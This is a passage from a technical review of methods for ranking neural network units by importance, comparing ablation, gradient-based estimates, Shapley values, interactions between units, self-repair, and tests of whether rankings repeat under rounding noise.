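Spearman's correlation between the zero-ablation and noise columns is exactly 0, though neither column contains an error. The correlation between zero and mean ablation is 0.38, and leaving out unit F raises it to 1.

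Estimation error affects only a few entries. Gradient times activation estimates zero ablation and is wrong only for C, which lowers the correlation between those columns to 0.75. Gradient times standard deviation estimates the noise column and is wrong for C, D and E, and the correlation is 0.59. F's estimate is correct, but F ranks third by the estimate and last by the measured change, because C, D and E, which should rank above it, have estimates of zero.

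In a real network, one can separate the two causes by computing both rankings with the same class score, inputs and replacement value, and with the other units in the same state. Any remaining disagreement is error, either in an estimate or in the measured effects. Measured effects can be wrong because, as Mishra found, the effect of a single neuron can be smaller than the rounding noise.

### Different replacement values

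In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) made this separation in a model of the fruit fly's visual system. The model is wired according to a map of the fly's brain and trained to estimate motion in video. Dhawan ranked connections instead of units. The connections fall into 604 classes, each with one strength shared by all the contacts from one cell type to another.

In ten trained versions of the model, Dhawan replaced each connection's signal in turn and measured what share of the response to a moving grating was lost. The replacement was zero, the signal's mean on other movies, or the signal during a contrasting movie. Dhawan then compared these losses with two scores, each computed for a particular replacement value. The table gives the average Spearman correlations.

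| Replacement in the score | Replacement in the intervention | First-order score | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zero | 0.900 | 0.777 |
| Zero | Mean | 0.190 | 0.122 |
| Mean | Mean | 0.884 | 0.565 |
| Zero | Contrasting movie | 0.279 | 0.218 |
| Contrasting movie | Contrasting movie | 0.813 | 0.638 |

The first two rows use the same scores, so the drop from 0.900 to 0.190 comes entirely from changing the intervention. Because these scores correlate at 0.900 with one set of measured effects and at 0.190 with the other, the two sets can't correlate with each other above about 0.60. Dhawan therefore attributes most of the discrepancy to a mismatch between the causal question and the score.

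The results also depend on which mean is used. Dhawan tried replacing each connection's signal with its mean on the same movie and with its mean on other movies, and the two sets of effects correlated at only 0.785. A mean from the same movie puts some information about that movie back into the network.

Integrated gradients did worse than a single gradient even with the right replacement value, probably because its path changed all 604 connections together, while the intervention changed only one. Whole cell types are more like hidden units than single connections are. For cell types, Dhawan reports a correlation of 0.60 between the effects of silencing each type and integrated gradients at a gate on its output.

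The replacement value doesn't always matter this much. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* scored neurons in language models twice, once with zero as the replacement value and once with each neuron's activation on a contrasting sentence. The two rankings were identical for the top 50 neurons and shared 944 of the top 1,024. This would happen if most of these neurons had activations close to zero on the contrasting sentence, because the two replacement values would then be nearly the same.

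In the same study, blocking the gradient from passing through later MLP layers had more effect. The main score did this and so missed contributions that those layers process further. Letting the gradient through changed the broader ranking but not the study's conclusions.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* picked out important neurons for six tasks in five language models, set each task's neurons to zero together and measured the loss of accuracy. Its conclusions also held with mean ablation. This is reassuring about whether a selected group matters, but it is weaker evidence about rankings, because the study chose each group beforehand and never ranked single neurons by ablation. A unit like F could move from first to last in a ranking without much changing the damage from ablating a large group.

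### Errors on the same question

In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) scored the connections of a small language model that completes the documentation of Python functions, first by activation patching and then by a first-order estimate of the same effects. The two methods agreed poorly, with the estimates explaining only 27% of the variance in the measured effects (R² = 0.27).

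The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, from which Syed and colleagues infer that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. The slope is poor evidence for this, because scatter alone flattens a fitted line. The R² of 0.27 corresponds to a correlation of 0.52, so the slope would be 0.52 even if the two sets of scores had equal spread.

Their evidence for individual connections is better. They took the connections with unusually large estimates and moved each activation gradually to its replacement value. The score changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so the estimates, which assume the initial rate continues, were too large. Gradient times activation can overestimate effects in a similar way, as Dhamdhere and colleagues warned. Suppose a unit contributes max(a − 1, 0) to the score and its activation a is 1.1. The gradient is 1, so the estimated effect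 of removing the unit is 1.1, but the actual effect is 0.1. The opposite happens with unit C, where the gradient misses a real effect.

The first-order estimate fails for every unit with some scores, such as the KL divergence from the intact network's output, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence is zero for the intact network and can't be negative, so the intact network is at its minimum and all the gradients are zero. For this reason, Syed and colleagues used task-specific scores such as the logit difference. Ablation measures the change after a full-sized step, so it still works with the KL divergence.

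The size of the error also depends on the network. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, compared activation patching with its first-order estimate in two models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. They altered the instruction, for example by changing "left" to "right", and used the error in the predicted movement as the score. The Spearman correlation between the two methods was 0.972 in GR00T N1.7 and 0.097 in π0.5.

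Instructions about direction caused some of the disagreement between estimated and measured effects in π0.5. For these instructions, the estimated effect in several layers was close to zero or slightly positive, while the measured effect was strongly negative. Leaving them out raised the Spearman correlation to 0.251, which is still low. Wulff and Cangelosi suggest that nonlinear effects accumulate over the later layers, and that changes of direction may cross a threshold.

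These measurements are for the attention output of entire layers, not single units. Replacing a whole vector is a much larger change than replacing one of its numbers, so the effects of single units in π0.5 might be easier to estimate. But the replacements in GR00T N1.7 were equally broad, and the estimates there were accurate. Zhang and Wang's error rates for the most important attention heads also varied, from 18% for GPT-2 on one task to 61% for Gemma-2-9B on another. Accurate estimates in one network are therefore a weak reason to skip measuring at least a sample of units directly in the next.

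### Scores for five-neuron layers

In *Shannon observables*, Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) tested several scores against single-neuron ablations in small digit classifiers. They trained ten networks, each with three hidden layers of five neurons, then set one neuron at a time to zero and recorded the drop in test accuracy. The table shows the Spearman correlation between each score and that drop, with 50 neurons per layer across the ten networks.

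| Score | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Size of incoming weights | 0.36 | −0.25 | 0.27 |
| Size of outgoing weights | 0.12 | 0.57 | 0.28 |
| Standard deviation of activation | 0.40 | −0.25 | 0.20 |
| Mean absolute activation | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.29 |
| Gradient × activation, absolute value | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Vulnerability is their own measure and involves no perturbation. It is based on mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. For neuron i,

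vulnerability(i) = I(activation of i; digit, given the layer's other activations) / I(all the layer's activations; digit).

The numerator is the information about the digit that the layer would lose without neuron i. Fixing the neuron at any constant deletes exactly this information, so vulnerability sets a lower limit on the damage. The damage can be larger because the constant may also disrupt the later layers. Even a perfect calculation of vulnerability would therefore not reproduce the ablation ranking.

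Gradient times activation did far worse here than similar scores did in the image classifiers of Molchanov and colleagues, where correlations with measured importance reached 0.999. Part of the gap probably arises because Gutknecht and colleagues took the gradient of the loss on the training images but measured damage by accuracy on test images. The networks classified 99.89% of the training images correctly, so the gradient of the loss must have been tiny on most of them, and a few difficult images could dominate the average.

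Estimation error probably contributed too. The neurons used tanh, an S-shaped function with outputs between −1 and 1, and most activations were close to one of those limits. Setting such a neuron to zero is a large change, and in a layer of five it removes a fifth of the signals. This saturation also made the activation statistics uninformative, since nearly every neuron was strongly active on nearly every image.

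With 50 neurons, a correlation of 0.20 is compatible with true values from about −0.1 to 0.5, so the data don't show that gradient times activation is useless within a layer. Pooling the layers made the score look worse than it was. Its correlation across all 150 neurons was −0.30, even though the correlation within each layer was positive, because the typical size of the score differed between layers. Vulnerability still had a pooled correlation of 0.72.

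Vulnerability is hard to use in larger networks. Gutknecht and colleagues made it computable by rounding every activation to one of eight levels during both training and testing. In an image-compressing network with up to 2,048 activations per layer, the total vulnerability of each layer was zero up to numerical error, so it could not be used to rank the units. Gradient scores don't have this problem, and their estimates of the effect of removing a unit should usually be better in wider layers, where removing one unit is a smaller change.

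### Agreement at the top of the list

Many users need only the top of a ranking, and two scores can put the same units there in different orders. Dhawan tested how well the first-order scores identified the 20 connections with the largest effects under mean replacement. One of these 20 outranked a connection outside the group 97.0% of the time when the score used the mean and 93.3% of the time when it used zero.

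That test is lenient because 584 of the 604 connections are outside the top 20, so it understates how much the choice of replacement value matters. The score's top 20 contained about 13 of the right connections with the mean and 10 with zero, while a random list would contain fewer than one. Among the connections that reached a true top 100, the rank correlation was 0.783 with the mean and only 0.132 with zero. A mismatched score can therefore help to find candidates, but it ranks them poorly.

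Different methods can pick top units with very different effects, as Dhamdhere and colleagues found in an image classifier. Removing filters one at a time, starting with the highest conductance, changed the predicted class after an average of 3.7 filters, and only 3 of 100 images needed more than 10. Removing the ten filters with the highest internal influence changed the prediction for only 5 images. It would be hard to predict such a large difference from the scores' correlations with the effects of single removals, which were 0.79 for conductance and 0.487 for internal influence.

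*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* compared scores by testing groups built from the neurons they selected. On each of a million texts, every score picked the top five neurons per layer of Llama-3.1-8B for the prediction of the next token. The researchers grouped neurons that often appeared together, keeping groups of up to 128, and tested each group on new texts by setting neurons to zero. A group explained a prediction if, within some set of layers,

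- removing the group changed the prediction substantially,
- removing all the MLP neurons changed it substantially too, and
- removing all of them except the group left it almost unchanged.

In the last two tests, the researchers also kept a few neurons that were important on a large share of all texts. Coverage is the percentage of texts for which at least one group passed all three tests.

| Score used to pick neurons | Coverage (%) |
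|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94 |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04 |
| Gradient alone | 6.31 |
| Activation × size of outgoing weights | 2.74 |
| Activation alone | 2.72 |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53 |
| Shuffled groups | 2.91 |

This is good evidence for combining the gradient with the activation. The first two rows are harder to separate, because all the tests set neurons to zero and activation times gradient estimates the effect of doing that. The standardised score might have done better with mean ablation. The choice of class score mattered to a similar degree. Coverage fell to 8.88% when the log-probability of the actual next token replaced that of the model's top prediction, and to 8.74% when the margin between the top two predictions was used instead.

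The researchers made the shuffled groups by exchanging neurons between successful groups from the first row, so these neurons had already been selected using the best score. The last row therefore doesn't show that activation alone is worse than choosing neurons at random. Coverage also depends on how well the grouping step works, so it doesn't directly measure a ranking's accuracy.

A separate check compared activation times gradient with earlier work that had found neurons for addition in one layer of the same model. The earlier researchers had learned the directions in the activations that carry the answer, then selected neurons whose outgoing weights align with them. The top 40 neurons by activation times gradient included 17 of the 28 they had found for sums, and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays. Picking 40 of the layer's 14,336 neurons at random would usually include none of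 those found earlier. The two methods work very differently, so their agreement is more informative than agreement between two gradient scores.

### Two estimates compared with each other

One can compare two estimates without measuring the actual effects, but it is then hard to tell which estimate is wrong. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* compared RelP, which modifies the backward pass, with a version of integrated gradients. Both are meant to estimate the effects of activation patching. Their scores for attention heads and MLP blocks on the same example had an average Spearman correlation of only 0.36.

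For neurons, the study made one list per task with integrated gradients and another with RelP, each containing the neurons in the top 10% on at least half of the task's examples. Only 16% of the neurons on either list were on both. If the lists were equally long, they shared about 28% of their neurons. Both methods' lists still passed an ablation test. Removing the neurons listed for a task lowered its accuracy more than removing those listed for other tasks, by 29.4 percentage points with integrated gradients and 26.8 with RelP. Passing such a test shows that a list contains neurons the task depends on, but a quite different list can pass it too.

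High agreement between estimates can also mislead. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, by Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, compares six ways of ranking neurons by how well they encode a concept, such as a part of speech. The best methods shared more than 60% of their top neurons. Fan and colleagues treat agreement as a sign of correctness, so they score a method higher when the others select the same neurons. But none of the six methods disturbs a neuron, so their agreement doesn't show that the network uses the neurons to make its predictions.

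Voting can also mislead when several methods share a flaw. In the six-unit network, the gradient, gradient times activation, and gradient times standard deviation all give C a score of zero. In a vote, these three scores would outweigh the one from zero ablation, even though removing C lowers the class score by 4 points.

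## Units that back up or cancel one another

Most of the scores compared so far describe one unit in an otherwise intact network, so they can be right about every unit and still be misleading about a group. In the six-unit network, removing D or E alone leaves the class score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 3. Pruning every unit with an individual effect of zero would delete both and lose those 3 points.

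### Backup, cooperation and cancellation

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, takes such combinations into account. To compute it, one removes the units one at a time without restoring any, records how far the score drops at each step, and averages each unit's drop over every possible order. Removing D lowers the score by 3 in the half of the orders where E is already gone and by nothing in the rest, so D's average is 1.5. E's is 1.5 for the same reason. The order makes no difference to the other four units, so their Shapley values equal their zero-ablation effects, and the six values add up to 18.

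The interaction between two units is their joint effect minus their two single effects:

I(i, j) = effect of removing both − effect of removing i − effect of removing j.

For D and E it is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3. These units back each other up, meaning that either can supply the whole of their shared contribution.

Two units cooperate if the score depends on having both. Suppose units G and H each have an activation of 1 and together contribute 3·G·H to the score. Removing either one lowers the score by 3, and removing the other as well lowers it no further. The interaction is the joint effect minus the two single effects, or 3 − 3 − 3 = −3. Adding the single effects would predict a loss of 6 instead of 3.

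Cancellation occurs when one unit raises the score and another lowers it. If unit G adds 3 and unit H independently subtracts 3, their interaction is zero and removing either one alone measures its effect correctly, but removing both leaves the score unchanged. H may instead respond to G, subtracting 2 only when G adds 3. Removing G then also removes H's response, so the score falls by 1 rather than 3.

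| Pair | Effect of removing the first | Effect of removing the second | Effect of removing both | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup (D and E) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 | 1.5 and 1.5 |
| Cancellation, independent | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 3 and −3 |
| Cancellation, H responds to G | 1 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 and −1 |

If units interact only in pairs, a unit's Shapley value is its single effect plus half of each of its interactions. Backup units and cooperating units can therefore have the same Shapley value, even though removing one backup unit has no effect and removing one cooperating unit causes a 3-point drop. Anyone who plans to remove just one unit still needs to know its single effect.

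Units that back each other up are easy to find in a small network. Meyes and colleagues removed pairs of units from the first hidden layer of their digit classifier. For one pair, the network misread more than half of the 6s only when both units were removed. Removing two units together can also improve accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Removing units 5 and 10 together raised accuracy on the digit 5 by 5.16 percentage points, while removing them separately raised it by 3.14 and 0.45 points.

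*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect of patching one component of a language model already contains interaction terms, because it depends on the state of the other components. In GPT-2, on sentences like the one about John and Mary, these terms hid the effects of some components and inflated those of others. The paper proves that the interaction terms grow with the distance between the original and patched activations, and are negligible where the model is nearly linear between the two. Small perturbations are therefore likely to miss backup. For example, lowering both D and E by 10% leaves the score at 18.

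### Every subset of 12 neurons

Even 1,000 units form 499,500 pairs, so measuring all the interactions in a large network is impractical. Measuring all those within a small group is feasible. Yavuz measured the effects of all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons in small language models.

Yavuz ranked the neurons by a first-order score and then measured the effects of individual neurons, covering every neuron in two layers for one task and the top 300 for the other. Yavuz then formed a group from the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimated effect. The group was selected on one prompt and kept fixed afterwards.

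In the first task, Qwen3-0.6B chose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting all 12 neurons to zero lowered the logit difference by 27%. The effects of zeroing each neuron alone added up almost perfectly. Their sums explained 99% of the variance in the effects of zeroing subsets, with a slope of 1.00, and no pair interacted above the threshold.

The second task used two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. Yavuz replaced the 12 neurons' activations with those from the simpler question of who the main character is, and measured the difference between the logits for Scar and Simba.

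| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which the full group made the model prefer the intermediate name | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Variance explained by summing single effects (R²) | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Slope | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Pairs with an interaction above the threshold | 4 of 726 | 7 of 726 | 11 of 660 |
| Of the questions in the first row, those with two non-overlapping subsets that each sufficed | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

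The slopes mean that subsets typically had about 80% of the effect predicted from the single effects. This is compatible with so few large interactions. A 20% shortfall spread over the 66 pairs in a group averages 0.3% of the total per pair, while the threshold for a large interaction was at least 5% of the full group's effect.

The full group was rarely needed to change the preferred name. The smallest subset that did so had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question and the model. Often, either of two subsets with no neuron in common could change the name, but this doesn't show that they back each other up. Suppose the logit difference is 4 and each of 12 neurons lowers it by 1, with no interactions. Any five neurons will reverse the preference, so there are many non-overlapping pairs of sufficient subsets. Yavuz's results are consistent with this explanation. Such pairs existed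 for 13 of 15 questions with an original difference below 4, and for 4 of 13 with a larger one, although Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data.

The groups worked on rephrased versions of the same question, where the ranking of the subsets' effects had a correlation of 0.97–0.98 with the original ranking. They did not transfer to other two-step questions, where the group's median effect was 9–18% of the original logit difference, compared with 152–189% on its own question. The groups for capitals transferred to new questions, lowering the logit difference by 24%, but their neurons had nearly constant activations, so removing them took away much the same signal from every question.

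This is good evidence that individual effects roughly add up among neurons that already rank high. We can infer little from it about backup in the rest of the network, because the selection rule favours neurons with large effects of their own. The rule would never select D and E, which have neither a measured effect nor a gradient.

### Self-repair

Backup can also come from later layers. McGrath and colleagues compared the direct and total effects of each layer in their 7-billion-parameter language model on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's top token, with everything else held at its normal value. The total effect is how much that logit falls when the layer is ablated and the later layers are free to respond. In most cases the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least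 as large because ablation can also disrupt the later layers.

The later layers compensated in two ways. After one attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer contributed more, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers that normally lower the top token's logit also lowered it less. For ablations at the middle layers, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Dropout can't be the cause, because the model was trained without it.

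Ablation correctly measures what happens when a layer is missing, but it understates the layer's direct contribution in the intact network. McGrath and colleagues showed this only for whole layers, so it matters for ranking hidden units only if it also happens with smaller components.

Rushing and Nanda (2024) found self-repair for single attention heads, on ordinary text and in several model families, in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They measure it as the head's direct effect on the correct logit minus the drop in that logit when the head is ablated. If a head adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have repaired 0.3. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

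Part of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and enlarges everything that remains. A 2% enlargement raises a correct-token logit of 15 by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the number as a rough guide. Another part comes from a few neurons in the last MLP layer that normally counteract the head's effect and do so less after the ablation. These neurons differed between prompts. In one model, no neuron was among the ten that contributed most to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

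Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) provide the most direct evidence for single neurons. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* examines how four language models judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53–57% of the logit difference between the right and wrong verdicts. They moved these core neurons in steps from their normal activations towards their activations on a matching statement of the opposite kind, and measured the contributions of 81 later components, including MLP neurons. The contributions of 68 components changed roughly linearly. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", which supported the right verdict more as the signal from the core neurons weakened.

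A backup that switched on only after a failure would show no change at first and then a jump. Ahmad and colleagues therefore conclude that self-repair is the release of an opposition that was already present, as with H in the last row of the table of pairs. The straight lines support this conclusion for the components they tested. But the study covered a single task and only components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false", so it may have missed dormant backups of other kinds. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses they checked, far less than in the earlier work on heads, possibly because swapping a neuron's activation for another normal value need not shorten the residual stream.

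Components also often oppose one another when nothing has been ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer's output tends to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed with it. GPT-2 doesn't show this pattern, but its heads do show self-repair, so correction between layers can't fully explain self-repair.

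Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components matter far more than the rest, so they usually stay at the top of a ranking even when self-repair reduces their measured effects by a large proportion. Components near a cutoff are more likely to end up on the wrong side of it, because the degree of repair varies between components.

### Shapley values for 17,216 filters

Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, estimated Shapley values for every filter of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier. With n filters, the value of filter i is

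φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ [V(S and i) − V(S)] / C(n − 1, |S|), with the sum running over all sets S of other filters.

V(S) is the network's accuracy with only the filters in S intact, and C(n − 1, |S|) is the number of sets of that size. The sum has 2^17,215 terms, so they estimated it by sampling:

1. Put the filters in a random order.
2. Remove them one at a time in that order, fixing each at its mean output, and record the change in accuracy on 128 random images.
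3. When accuracy falls below a set threshold, count all the remaining changes as zero and draw a new order.
4. Keep a confidence interval for each filter's value, and continue measuring only the filters whose interval contains the 100th-largest value.

The last step concentrates sampling on filters whose place in the top 100 is uncertain. In a smaller network, it cut the number of samples about elevenfold, and its values had a rank correlation of 0.988 with those from full sampling. Inception-v3 still took about 3,000 orders and 45 million forward passes, or 21 hours on 100 machines. Removing each filter once takes 17,216 passes per batch, about 2,600 times fewer.

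The filters with the highest Shapley values matter a great deal together. Removing the top 10 lowered accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, while removing 20 random filters had no effect. When filters were ranked by conductance, reducing accuracy to chance required removing twice as many. For four individual classes, removing the filters with the highest Shapley values also did more damage than removing those with the largest single effects. In a network that classifies faces by gender, removing filters with negative Shapley values raised accuracy on Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%.

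Ghorbani and Zou report that conductance took about as much computation, but they calculated it separately for each filter. The simpler form that Shrikumar and colleagues found would need only 5,000 forward and backward passes for the whole network, using Ghorbani and Zou's 100 images and 50 steps per image.

One objection to Shapley values is that they average over networks that never occur. Every number of missing units gets equal weight, so half of the average comes from networks missing more than half of their units. Rushing and Nanda warn that even one ablation can produce activations that no input would produce. Thousands of ablations make this far more likely.

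The objection applies less to the ranking of Inception-v3's filters than to Shapley values in general. That network stops working after losing a random tenth of its filters, so over 90% of the changes in each order counted as zero. In practice, the ranking reflects what a filter contributes when up to a tenth of the others are missing. COAR, the regression method of Shah and colleagues, estimates something similar by removing random groups of 5–10% of the units. The objection applies in full when the score is a logit, because a logit keeps changing long after the network has stopped classifying anything correctly.

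### Groups, fixed orders and re-ranking

Several other procedures reveal interactions with less computation. The table gives the number of forward passes each procedure takes for N units on one batch, and what it would show for D and E.

| Procedure | Forward passes | Result for D and E |
|---|---|---|
| Remove each unit alone | N | 0 and 0 |
| Remove units cumulatively in a fixed order | N | 0 for the first removed, 3 for the second |
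| Remove each unit and each pair | N(N + 1)/2 | Interaction of 3 |
| Re-rank after each removal | N(N + 1)/2 | The survivor rises from 0 to 3 |
| Shapley values from m random orders | m·N | About 1.5 each |

Ablating a whole group takes one pass, but it reveals backup only if the group contains all the units that can replace one another. If accuracy barely changes, the result is hard to interpret. Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020), in *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, removed randomly chosen units from a layer in three small image classifiers, and accuracy changed only marginally until nearly half the layer was gone. The remaining units may have backed up the missing ones, or many of the missing ones may have been unimportant. Helpful and harmful effects can also cancel in a group of 100 neurons.

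Amjad and colleagues preferred to remove units cumulatively in ranked order, because removing one unit from an oversized network often has no measurable effect. In the fourth hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked neurons before the network could no longer classify images, although 100 of those neurons were enough for full accuracy. The gap shows how redundant the layer is, but not which neurons can replace which. When units back one another up, removing them in a single order also credits their shared contribution entirely to the last one removed.

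Re-ranking the units after each removal handles this better. Once D is removed, E's effect is 3 instead of 0, so a pruning method that measures the remaining units again will keep E. For 1,000 units, this takes about 500,000 passes. Removing units in small batches reduces that number, as does rescoring with a gradient method, which needs only one backward pass per removal but may miss some effects.

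*Conditional Co-Ablation* uses the same idea to search for backups. It removes a set of important attention heads, then ranks the other heads by how much their ablation effects have grown. The paper explains that the removal is necessary because scores of single units in the intact network can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. D, for example, has a gradient and an effect of zero, as does a unit with no outgoing connections. The method worked on eight models besides GPT-2, but only for heads. It also finds only the backups of the components it removes, so it would identify E only if D was among them.

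A search for backup connections can find none. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the connections that four models use to tell living things from objects, then ranked the remaining connections again. No small set of the remaining connections restored the behaviour in any of the models. The search looked only for small sets, so a backup spread over many connections could still exist.

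McGrath and colleagues caution that, in repeated ablation, each score after the first removal describes a network that has already compensated, so the later ranks may not reflect how the intact network works. This matters little for pruning, where the damaged network is the one that will be used, and removing the lowest-ranked units first and re-ranking the rest is a good choice. To explain a prediction of the intact network, it is better to keep the effect of removing each unit alone and also measure the effect of removing the selected units together. If the joint effect is well above the sum of the individual effects, the selected units probably back one another up; if it is well below, they probably cooperate. This test takes one extra pass, but finding backups outside the selected group requires measuring the remaining units again.

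## Checking whether a ranking repeats

A ranking comes from a limited number of inputs and from hardware that rounds its results, so part of the order is chance. Five tests help to show how much:

1. Rank the units separately on two halves of the inputs and correlate the two rankings.
2. Apply a sham perturbation, no larger than a rounding error, and record how far the score moves. This gives the noise floor.
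3. Redraw the inputs many times, rank the units each time, and give every unit an interval of ranks.
4. Compare the joint effect of the top units with the effects of random sets of the same size.
5. Intervene on the top units again, using inputs that played no part in the ranking.

If one stores each unit's effect on each input, splitting and redrawing the inputs takes no further passes through the network.

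### Two halves of the data

Each half contains only half of the inputs, so its ranking is noisier than the full one. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If r is the correlation between the halves, two full-sized samples should correlate at about

reliability = 2r/(1 + r).

For example, a split-half correlation of 0.73 gives a reliability of 0.84. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the formula in a study of how irrelevant context changes language models' answers. It also points out that noise weakens the correlation between two sets of scores. If two methods each have a reliability of 0.5 and their errors are independent, they will correlate at only about 0.5 even if they measure the same thing.

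The two halves of a single split may agree by chance, so it is better to average over several splits. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses ten random splits and compares only the top 100 connections from each half. In one model, Gemma-3-12B, the top connections for open-ended judgments repeated well but did not reproduce the model's behaviour. A biased score can repeat perfectly. For example, gradient times activation gives unit C a score of zero on every input, so both halves give it the same wrong score.

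A correlation over all units can also hide agreement at the top of the ranking. If 1,000 of a model's 250,880 neurons keep exactly the same top places in both halves and the rest fall in random order, Spearman's correlation is only about 0.01. In a small network, the correlation can be high even when most of the order is random. If two of six units always come first and second and the other four are in random order, the average correlation is 0.71.

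### The noise floor

Changing the batch size is one such sham perturbation, but a few runs aren't enough. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* found that about half of these disturbances were exactly zero in 16-bit formats, while one in a thousand exceeded six times the smallest possible step. It is therefore better to use a high percentile of many runs, or the largest discrepancy, as Yavuz did.

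In *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), the rounding noise at each batch size behaved like an independent draw, so averaging over several batch sizes should reduce the error. The noise was small but still reordered items that were nearly tied.

Rounding error can also look like a real finding. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) measured a change in activations that seemed to be the same for every task. In 32-bit arithmetic, the change shrank to 14–23% of its bfloat16 size, so most of it was rounding error.

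### A quarter of the noise floor

Mishra applied the first two tests to the neurons of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The score was the loss on the reasoning text for mathematical word problems. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024, against a noise floor of 0.0001. Larger groups gave more repeatable results:

| Neurons removed together | Split-half rank correlation |
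|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Mishra also compared the joint effects of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sums of their single effects. Removing the group raised the loss in 45 cases, but the sum was negative in all 50, so the signs disagreed in 90% of groups. The joint effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum. Mishra concludes that single effects cancel and that attribution to single neurons is "ill-posed" whichever estimator is used. Mishra recommends scoring groups of at least about 100 neurons instead.

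The results do show that this experiment could not rank typical neurons. The broader conclusion is much less secure.

The correlations in the table would rise with group size in roughly this way even if every neuron had a definite effect. If the effects are independent and add up, and each measurement has the same amount of noise, the split-half correlation for groups of G neurons is G/(G + c), where c depends on the noise. Setting c to 28 reproduces the value for groups of 100 and predicts 0.03 for single neurons and 0.52 for groups of 30, not far from the measured 0.059 and 0.367. The rise therefore doesn't require anything special to happen at 100 neurons. The formula can't produce the measured −0.366, which suggests that some of these correlations rest on few groups and are imprecise. With m times as many inputs, a correlation of r should rise to m·r/(1 + (m − 1)·r), so 0.059 would reach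 0.7 with about 37 times as many. If the true correlation is zero, more inputs won't raise it.

Part of the noise came from running the models in bfloat16. The smallest disturbance in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* was 8,192 times smaller in 32-bit arithmetic than in fp16, which makes it about 65,000 times smaller than in bfloat16. If Mishra's floor became even 650 times smaller, the median effect would be more than 100 times the floor.

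The floor also doesn't apply equally to every estimator. Ablation subtracts two almost equal losses, which leaves mostly rounding error if the difference is tiny. Backpropagation computes the gradient without that subtraction, so its rounding errors are relative to the size of the numbers involved. Mishra's neuron scores came from attribution patching and had a rank correlation of 0.65 with true ablation for neurons sampled from across the ranking. Scores can't correlate at 0.65 with measurements that are only rounding noise, though Mishra counts this result as a failed check.

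Whether a ranking repeats also depends on the score. Averaging the loss over a long text dilutes any effect confined to a few tokens. If removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.05 at one token in 500, the average rises by only 0.0001, which is no more than the noise floor. A logit difference at that token could show the effect clearly. In the models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of such a difference.

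A median also gives little information about the strongest neurons. When Mishra removed the top 1% of neurons by estimated importance, the loss rose by 0.70, compared with 0.007 to 0.085 for random groups. If the effects are additive, that is about 0.0003 per neuron, or three times the floor. The split-half correlation of 0.059 is also compatible with a stable top group, since it is the value expected if the top 2% ranked identically in both halves and the rest were in random order.

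All 50 sums were negative, which also weakens the evidence for cancellation, because simple cancellation should make the sums positive in some groups and negative in others. A shared error could have made them all negative. Each single effect uses the same intact loss, so an error in that loss enters the sum 100 times but the joint effect only once. An error of 0.00001, a tenth of the floor, would shift the sum by 0.001, which is probably about the size of the sums that Mishra found. If the single effects were gradient estimates, curvature could also have pushed them all in one direction, since Zhang and colleagues found that such errors tend to have the same sign on a given prompt. Real interactions between neurons remain possible.

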